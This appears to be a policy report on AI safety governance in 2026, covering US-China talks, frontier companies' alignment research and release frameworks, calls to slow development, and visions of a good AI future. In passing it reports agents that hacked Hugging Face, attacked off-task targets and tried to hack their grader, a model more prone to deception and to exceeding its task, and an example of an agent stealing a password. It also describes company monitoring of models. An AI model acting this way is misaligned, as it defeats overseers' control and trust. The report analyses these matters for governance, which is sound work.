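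In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss global rules and standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had a narrower agenda in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted the new channel to carry warnings about serious incidents. Public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

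Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. China's official summary included one line on AI, which mentioned better communication, preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent described the most concrete result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

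Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's list included joint safety research. Testing was included, which supports the view that governments turn to evaluations first, though here evaluations were a subject for cooperation with a rival. They suit cooperation because each side can describe how it tests a model without revealing how it built one. CAISI's tests of Chinese models instead help the United States measure its lead.

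### Cooperation without trust

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations. American policy in November partly resembled this advice. New restrictions on AI chips strained relations around the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). In September, Bessent, who was preparing the dialogue, had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Chinese officials who hear this may suspect that any American safety proposal is meant to hold their country back.

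The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* treats practical cooperation as a more serious possibility. The two countries disagree about technology and security, but both could suffer from AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats, unintended military escalation or a loss of human control. Thorbecke argues that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its power.

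The two views conflict less than they seem to, because some kinds of cooperation need much more trust than others. A promise not to train a model above a certain size provides no assurance if the other side can break it secretly. An incident warning needs less trust, but the recipient still has to decide whether it is true and complete. A published method for detecting deception needs hardly any, since Chinese researchers can test an American method on their own models. Even if McGuire is right about Beijing's negotiators, both countries could gain from published research like this.

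Some research would still be difficult to share, such as training methods that would also make agents more useful to an army. The autumn talks did not show which research the two governments could share, because neither publicly proposed a joint research project.

Chinese and American researchers have already been in contact. In October, a delegation from Concordia, a Chinese AI safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff and other employees, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The following month, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. Such rules would not necessarily prevent safety researchers from meeting, but they could make companies more cautious about working with Chinese models and the people who study them.

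## Frontier companies' research and release rules

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared what five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published about generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that the companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and that problems which appear once a product is in use, such as bias, received less attention. One might have expected competition to limit alignment research most at frontier companies, because they pay for it out of the same budget as the models they sell.

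### What companies publish

Strauss and colleagues took the 9,439 papers from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used OpenAI's model o3-mini to help identify the 1,178 papers (about one in eight) on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subcategories. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, and found large gaps in those areas.

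The companies favoured testing, but they also favoured alignment, which they supposedly neglect. But in this study, alignment means the training that follows a model's basic training, including fine-tuning and learning from human or AI feedback. Companies use the same methods to make chatbots helpful and polite. A company could publish dozens of such papers and still not know how to supervise a system that can outwit people.

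An older count gives a better idea of which alignment work companies left alone. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, went through everything relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted 80 papers into nine approaches, and noted two more that only academia and civil society had explored. They also considered how much incentive a company had to pursue each approach, whether or not it had published anything. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

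- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the causes
- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other
- safety by design, which aims at new kinds of system that are safe from the start, for example because of a formal proof about how they will behave

Neglecting multi-agent safety now looks like a serious mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as a swarm. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. More research on multi-agent safety might not have prevented this, but researchers would have known more about how such groups behave. The British government, through ARIA, funded long-term work on safety by design,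 which the companies had mostly neglected.

Silva and Oduro's newer count of conference papers combines those from companies and universities, so it does not establish whether companies stayed interested in alignment after March 2025.

### What a paper count leaves out

Some of the most expensive safety work produces hardly any papers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company expanded after the Hugging Face incident. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects on-call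 staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Building this took many engineers and a lot of computing power, and OpenAI described it in a blog post. In a publication count, it would weigh less than a student's paper about a tiny model. Companies also have good reason to keep some methods secret, because an attacker who knows how a safeguard works can look for ways around it. Publication counts may also overstate other work. Interpretability papers attract researchers to a company and reveal few commercial secrets, so a company may publish nearly all of its interpretability work and very little about how it tests for bioweapons.

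### Present products and more capable systems

Some alignment research makes today's products better. A company that trains a coding agent to admit when it has failed can sell a more reliable agent. Other research prepares for systems whose work people can no longer check. Training based on human ratings stops working for those systems.

In December 2023 an OpenAI team published an experiment on how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. The researchers had no superhuman AI to supervise, so they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. Many of the labels were wrong. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than the weaker model but not as good as it could have been with correct labels. People who supervise a more capable AI might likewise get only part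 of what they want from it.

The two kinds of research have since moved closer together. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, and a company that studies why its current agent cheats may learn something about later ones.

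In August 2026, OpenAI improved the reward models that score behaviour during training, trained its models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and tried to stop them exploiting weaknesses in graders and human oversight. All of this benefits customers. It is less clear that the same methods would work on a system whose deceptions nobody can detect, because a reward model can only penalise dishonesty that it detects.

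### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI had promised 20% of its secured computing power to the team that ran the GPT-2 experiment. It announced the team in July 2023, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align systems much more capable than people, a problem the company called superalignment.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20%.

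This episode is stronger evidence that racing companies neglect alignment research than any paper count is against it, because a company made a measurable promise and, by these accounts, broke it. The accounts came mostly from people who had left or were unhappy. Competition was probably not the only cause. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, which probably weakened the team's position in arguments about resources.

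OpenAI's promise covered only 20% of its 2023 stock of computing power, so even if the company had kept it, that amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If the total had doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), the share would have fallen to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of about 20%, this time for the extra computing power that monitoring requires, as a share of the power used by the monitored models. If those models used 30% of the company's chips, monitoring would use another 6%. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no figure. Amodei writes, also without a figure, that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them.

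According to OpenAI, research involving its most capable models could resume after the incident only in new, more secure environments, and for a while there were too few of these for everyone. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first. This gave alignment researchers priority over other researchers, at least for those weeks, but how much capacity they received is unknown.

### Release rules and rivals

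The companies' frontier safety frameworks covered capabilities first and added alignment later, in less precise terms. The table compares Anthropic's policy since February 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Risk reports on dangers such as weapons and automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
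| Alignment | Risk reports also cover sabotage by a misaligned model | Evidence of alignment is one of several possible safeguards | Exploratory levels for a model's ability to reason its way around human control |
| If rivals act differently | Some commitments depend on competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | Adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar rules |

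OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards are the most detailed. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, says publicly what it is doing, and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent a sudden collapse in standards but are less good at preventing a slow decline, because a series of changes can add up to a large increase in risk even if no single change increases it meaningfully.

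The reasoning behind such clauses works for misuse but not for misalignment. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the least protected model, so strict safeguards on other models add little once an unprotected one is available. But if two companies each release a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping control (an invented figure), the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%. A company's own alignment is no less important when a rival is reckless. A framework could therefore reasonably let competitors' behaviour affect its rules on bioweapons but not on deception.

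OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI law and overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a rival moves ahead, a company can change its voluntary rules but not its legal duties.

Outside assessments of the frameworks measure how well a company manages risk, not how much alignment research it funds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and responds to risks, and who is responsible. A company could score well by testing thoroughly and giving an independent committee real power, even with only a handful of alignment researchers.

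Governments can also slow a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised that, regardless of what others did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

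An Anthropic executive explicitly gave competition as a reason, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed weak regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the safeguards for the most capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve without the rest of the industry, and that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.

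A company that promises to pause at a certain level of capability needs a test that shows when a model has reached it. If the results are ambiguous, a company under commercial pressure can find a reason to continue, and the promise then offers no protection. This is a problem for anyone who sees evaluations as the dependable part of AI safety.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and periodic risk reports, some of which get outside review. According to TIME, it still promises to delay development, but now only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

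A promise that applies only to the leader is weak when the leading companies are close together. If three companies made it and each believed another was slightly ahead, none would have to stop. The old promise also gave safety researchers more leverage, because the next model would have been delayed if safeguards weren't ready in time. Under the new one, managers can publish a report that acknowledges the danger and continue.

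Anthropic's defence is that a careful company loses its influence if it falls behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this influence works. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff would then raise standards even as competition for customers lowered them. Amodei also admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. He is describing his own strategy, and his account doesn't show whether Anthropic has done more to raise standards or to speed up the field.

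### OpenAI shelves a model

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not, OpenAI withdrew a nearly finished model without waiting for other companies to act. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters relayed the story from The Wall Street Journal. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

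OpenAI had been tightening its standards since July. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. On 7 August it determined that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reasoned that this made alignment more urgent, because a model with such skills could cause harm without a malicious user. It introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before OpenAI could use it, even internally.

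OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but its successor, GPT-6.1, did worse on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, linked the problem to an improvement in the model's persistence, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

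For example, an agent might need a file it has no permission to open. It will fail the task without doing damage if it gives up quickly, but if it persists, it may look for the same information elsewhere, which is what the user wants, or steal a password. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages both kinds of persistence unless developers can tell them apart. A capability evaluation would show that the agent finished more tasks, but only an alignment evaluation would reveal that it had started to break rules.

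OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved is strong evidence that alignment has some influence on racing companies. The company rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, but released both with additional safeguards. In those months, OpenAI treated a bad result on an alignment evaluation as a stronger reason to withhold a model than a bad result on a capability evaluation.

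This one case is limited evidence, for several reasons. OpenAI both set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. Jackson gives the company a fair amount of credit but thinks that no private company should make such decisions, and a company in worse financial health might well have made a different one. Political pressure was also unusually high that week, because AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington the next day. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the decision may have been partly commercial.

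The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI lost some weeks, which matter in a close race, but it did not have to give up a generation of models. It is also unclear from the decision how much OpenAI spends on alignment research, since a small team can run the tests that lead a company to hold back a model. It may take many more researchers to find out why the model deceives people and how to train the next one not to, or a few weeks of adjustments may be enough to stop the deception without explaining its cause.

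OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applied the stricter approach more broadly. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. It acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, because the July incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

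### The call to pace the frontier

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 16 days after its main rivals joined it in calling for slower progress. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, by which he means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay in separate posts within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

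In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Nearly half of those who had signed by late July worked at Anthropic. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research that AI carries out.

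Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They may need the government's help with this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

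Amodei limited the second step with the condition that American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China. He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

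Unlike most arguments about the race, Amodei's centres on alignment research. He thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used them to advance alignment. The evaluators would help by assessing the alignment of the training process as well as the finished model. Yet the principles for legislation he proposed in November had five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. None is a minimum budget for alignment research, which the AI Futures Project has suggested. A company could obey the speed limits and use the time it gained to develop cheaper chips or better products.

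Critics doubt the motives behind the call for restraint. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should regulate itself. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accuses the American companies of protecting their market dominance while still expanding their computing power and releasing new models. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* considers a slowdown unlikely because the companies' incentives conflict.

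By early December the companies had done some of what they promised. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had held back one model and paused the training of others. Employees at both companies were pressing for more because they reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely (Thorbecke). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment turns out to be much harder than Amodei suggests, better tests and a slightly slower pace may not be enough.

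OpenAI has gone further in one respect, as it would work with other companies on common standards with or without government support, and it wants those standards to specify when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the limits OpenAI proposed at the end of November on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Under such a rule, research on monitoring and interpretability would directly influence whether a company may train its next model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or what a company would have to show to pass it.

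## Descriptions of a good future with highly capable AI

Neither Amodei's plan for slowing AI development nor OpenAI's proposed limits on capabilities describes how people would live if it worked. The leaders of AI companies have written about that elsewhere, sometimes at length, and so have a few researchers.

### Five questions for a vision

A positive vision has to be specific enough to guide choices. Five questions help to test whether it is:

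- Who holds power?
- How do people share the gains?
- What do people do once AI exceeds human ability in most work?
- How do people settle disagreements about the future?
- How does the world get there from here?

A text counts as answering a question if its answer rules out an option that someone might seriously propose. For example, "Every citizen should own a share of a national investment fund" rules out leaving all the profits to a few shareholders. The test measures how specific a vision is, not how desirable it is, so a would-be dictator's vision could answer all five questions.

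### Amodei's essays

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, describes the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It is most specific about health and poverty. In this future, AI helps defeat most diseases, and people in poor countries become healthier than people in rich countries are today. In Amodei's "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, an economy becomes about six times as large in ten years.

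He also argues that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, build up its AI quickly and keep key hardware from its adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining. This rules out an equal partnership between the United States and China, at least at the start.

The essay is much less definite about the economy. Amodei thinks human labour may eventually lose most of its economic value. He mentions a universal basic income, and an economy of AI systems that hands out resources to people, but he does not choose between them and thinks nobody has envisioned the answer well. He is more confident that people would still find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, since they already enjoy games and sports that others are far better at.

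Amodei's later essays fill some of the gaps. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) deals mainly with dangers, including job losses and concentrated wealth. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and, if job losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. Courts or a legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons. Citizens facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. But Amodei leaves the question of purpose to society, and thinks policy can mostly just give it time to find an answer.

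The 2024 essay is also an argument for speed, because the coalition has to build AI quickly to gain its lead. By June 2026 Amodei wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models, and by September he was calling for a slowdown, though not one that would let China catch up.

### OpenAI's plans

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* proposes that developers first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on. Altman does not suggest what the bounds should be or how a society that disagrees about them would decide.

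He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to invent new ones. The new jobs might look fake to us, much as ours would to a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago. He also expects the world to become rich enough to consider new policies on sharing wealth, but he does not name any.

This essay also favours speed. It ends with the hope that the world will "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Three months later, Altman (2025) set out plans for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

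OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of economic growth, a shift in taxation towards capital, shorter working hours and more jobs in care and education. It also proposes representative ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. These policies are fairly concrete, but OpenAI presents them as a starting point for discussion and doesn't say which should come first or what to do if they conflict.

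*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) promises a personal AGI for everyone on Earth and rejects automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous. It says that people would still decide what is worth doing, and that an international organisation should be able to slow frontier development when necessary. Yet the first of their company's three goals is to build an automated AI researcher, which could greatly speed up development. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment research needs such a system to progress fast enough. They may be right, but the system could also help build stronger models, and the plan does not reserve it for safety work.

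The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that the company had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman's remarks on speed also changed. In March he wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). By September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

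### What governments promise

Governments mostly promise growth, better services and national leadership. The New Delhi declaration aims for "welfare for all" through wide access to AI, and the American AI Action Plan aims for technological dominance. A country could achieve both without knowing how its people would live if employers no longer needed them. A cure for cancer would be wonderful in almost any society, so promising one doesn't help anyone choose between societies.

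Some observers think companies have gone further than governments in describing a good future with AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* calls OpenAI's April paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything public bodies have produced. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, quotes Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, who thinks most governments still treat AI as a technology problem rather than a structural economic shift. These are impressions, and some national AI strategies may be exceptions.

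Governments may have good reasons not to describe a good future with highly capable AI. A minister who described the end of paid work would alarm voters, perhaps about something that never happens. Many people in a democracy would also prefer that the state not decide what a good life is. But a government could still plan for how to share income and who should control the most capable systems.

### Research on what to aim for

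A few researchers study what a good future would look like as a subject of its own. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) opens a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes surviving (avoiding extinction or a takeover by AI) from flourishing (making the future good if people survive). He argues that work on flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as work on survival.

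In this argument, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance is 80%, and a typical surviving future achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* explains that raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would achieve the same increase. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise the expected value to 80%.

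The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a surviving future would already achieve 90% of the possible value, removing the risks to survival would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future would add only 8. So the argument works best for people who think a rich and peaceful world could still go badly wrong morally, for example if AI systems turned out to have interests that everyone ignored. MacAskill's *Better Futures* covers AI rights, the governance of space and collective decision-making.

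MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future. He does not describe a perfect society. Forethought published an essay on this idea in January 2026, followed by work on an international AGI project and on world government.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute asked the public for more detailed pictures through a worldbuilding contest with prizes worth up to $100,000. Entrants described 2045 in a world that had lived with AGI for at least five years without a major war, and supplied a timeline of how it got there. A contest like this produces many visions instead of one, but the rules had entrants assume peace, which is one of the hardest parts of a good future to achieve.

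The *AI 2027* team tried to write an ending it endorsed, but dropped it because they could not make it feel realistic as a story. In this ending, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after clear evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause and enforce it by monitoring computing power, and researchers take between one and 20 years to solve alignment. Many parties govern the project, and a large share of humanity has some power to vote on the AI's goals. Each person might receive some of the resources of space and trade them with others, under rules against blackmail. The team returned to the idea of a negotiated delay in a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

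The table shows how fully each text answers the five questions. "Partly" means the text gives an aim or several options but no definite answer. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might change a few.

| Text | Power | Gains | What people do | Disagreement | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
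| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| *20 Ideas* | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Built for broad benefit* | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI Action Plan | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, to national leadership |
| New Delhi declaration | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| *Better Futures* | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
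| Ending the *AI 2027* team wanted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these texts fully explains what people would do, which is probably the first thing most readers would ask. The unused ending covers the other four questions, but it is only an outline.

### Are visions worth having?

Very different futures are possible even if AI causes no disaster. With equally well-aligned AI, a few investors could own nearly everything, or everyone could have a comfortable income. People who care which of these happens need some idea of what they want before those with the most capable systems choose for them.

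Amodei adds that fear is not enough to make people rise above their quarrels and that they also need "something we're fighting for". A similar problem arose in games of Intelligence Rising, where states attacked because they expected the winner to impose its own system. But a vision makes cooperation easier only if the other side likes it too. Under Amodei's plan, China would receive the benefits after it gave up competing with the democracies, and Chinese leaders might well see that as a demand to surrender. The ending in *AI 2027* gives both sides more to gain.

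Visions of a good future may also be premature. Amodei himself suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting meaningless, and would not have understood how a modern economy provides for everyone. Anyone who describes the economy after human labour is probably making similar mistakes. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest objection to his own view. Viatopia is a reasonable reply, since a society can keep its options open without knowing where it will end up. Such a society still has to decide early who controls the first very capable systems, because that decision may be irreversible.

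A more serious objection is that a small group may impose its values on everyone else. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a developer at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he didn't prefer but thought much better than extinction. Teslo found this attitude common in San Francisco, and argues that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own future. In *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, Parekh (2026) would rather see billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two AIs in charge.

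Amodei replies that many attempts to imagine a good world end up in roughly the same place because they start from shared intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy. This is plausible for curing diseases and reducing poverty, but much less plausible for who should hold power. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead, while Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, wants safety to rest on a balance of power and opposes extreme concentration of power. If the heads of two American technology companies disagree about this, the rest of the world is unlikely to agree. A vision that specifies how people will vote or bargain avoids part of the objection, but someone would still have to write the voting rules.

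The easiest suspicion to understand is that these descriptions are advertising. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) finds that many of Altman's statements resemble "hustles" or "pitches". Quartz reads *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a positioning statement for Anthropic. In 2024, Amodei said that one reason he usually talked about risks was that AI companies praising the benefits of AI could sound like propagandists, but talking about risks evidently did not remove the suspicion.

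Velasco thinks OpenAI's April paper deserves consideration despite the company's interest in the outcome, but that this interest is a reason to make sure others finish the discussion. Whether a company supports its own proposals when they become law is a better test than its motive, and some evidence counts against OpenAI here. Goldman reports that a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law, even though the company's paper supports audits and incident reports. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He would be more impressed if the industry spent its lobbying money on the agenda.

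### Who pays for the work

Some institutional support exists. OpenAI has a "chief futurist", Joshua Achiam, and published three pieces in its *Intelligence Age* series between August and October 2026. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from OpenAI, offers fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The company had received more than 400 responses by June and was still reviewing possible recipients. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on model testing and job losses, but *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives no figure.

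Most of this money is for policy, which is only part of a vision of a good future. The British institute's grant programmes and the cost estimates for CAISI have no separate line for describing such a future. Funding secure jobs for a few researchers to do this work would be a small commitment for any government that expects superintelligence.

Visions of a good future with AI are common among companies, which published several in 2026 while competing hard, but official accounts of life after AI exceeds human ability in most work seem to be scarce. The existing visions are incomplete, and few people have the job of completing them. Companies' visions would carry more weight if they visibly affected business decisions. For example, Altman and Pachocki reject total automation, so OpenAI could name a profitable kind of automation that it will not sell.

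## Why evaluations and rivalry attract attention

There are six explanations for the attention that evaluations and rivals receive. One is that no single government or company has much reason to pay for work that would be useful to everyone, such as a good description of the future or much alignment research. The others concern deadlines, skills, fear of a rival, profit and the options that officials see. Several can be true at once, but they predict different things.

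### Everyone benefits, but who pays?

Suppose a piece of alignment research costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers (these figures are invented). It is worth 20 in total, twice its cost, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose 6. If three developers split the cost, each would gain about 0.7, while the other two would gain 4 each without paying, so every developer would prefer to be one of the two that don't pay.

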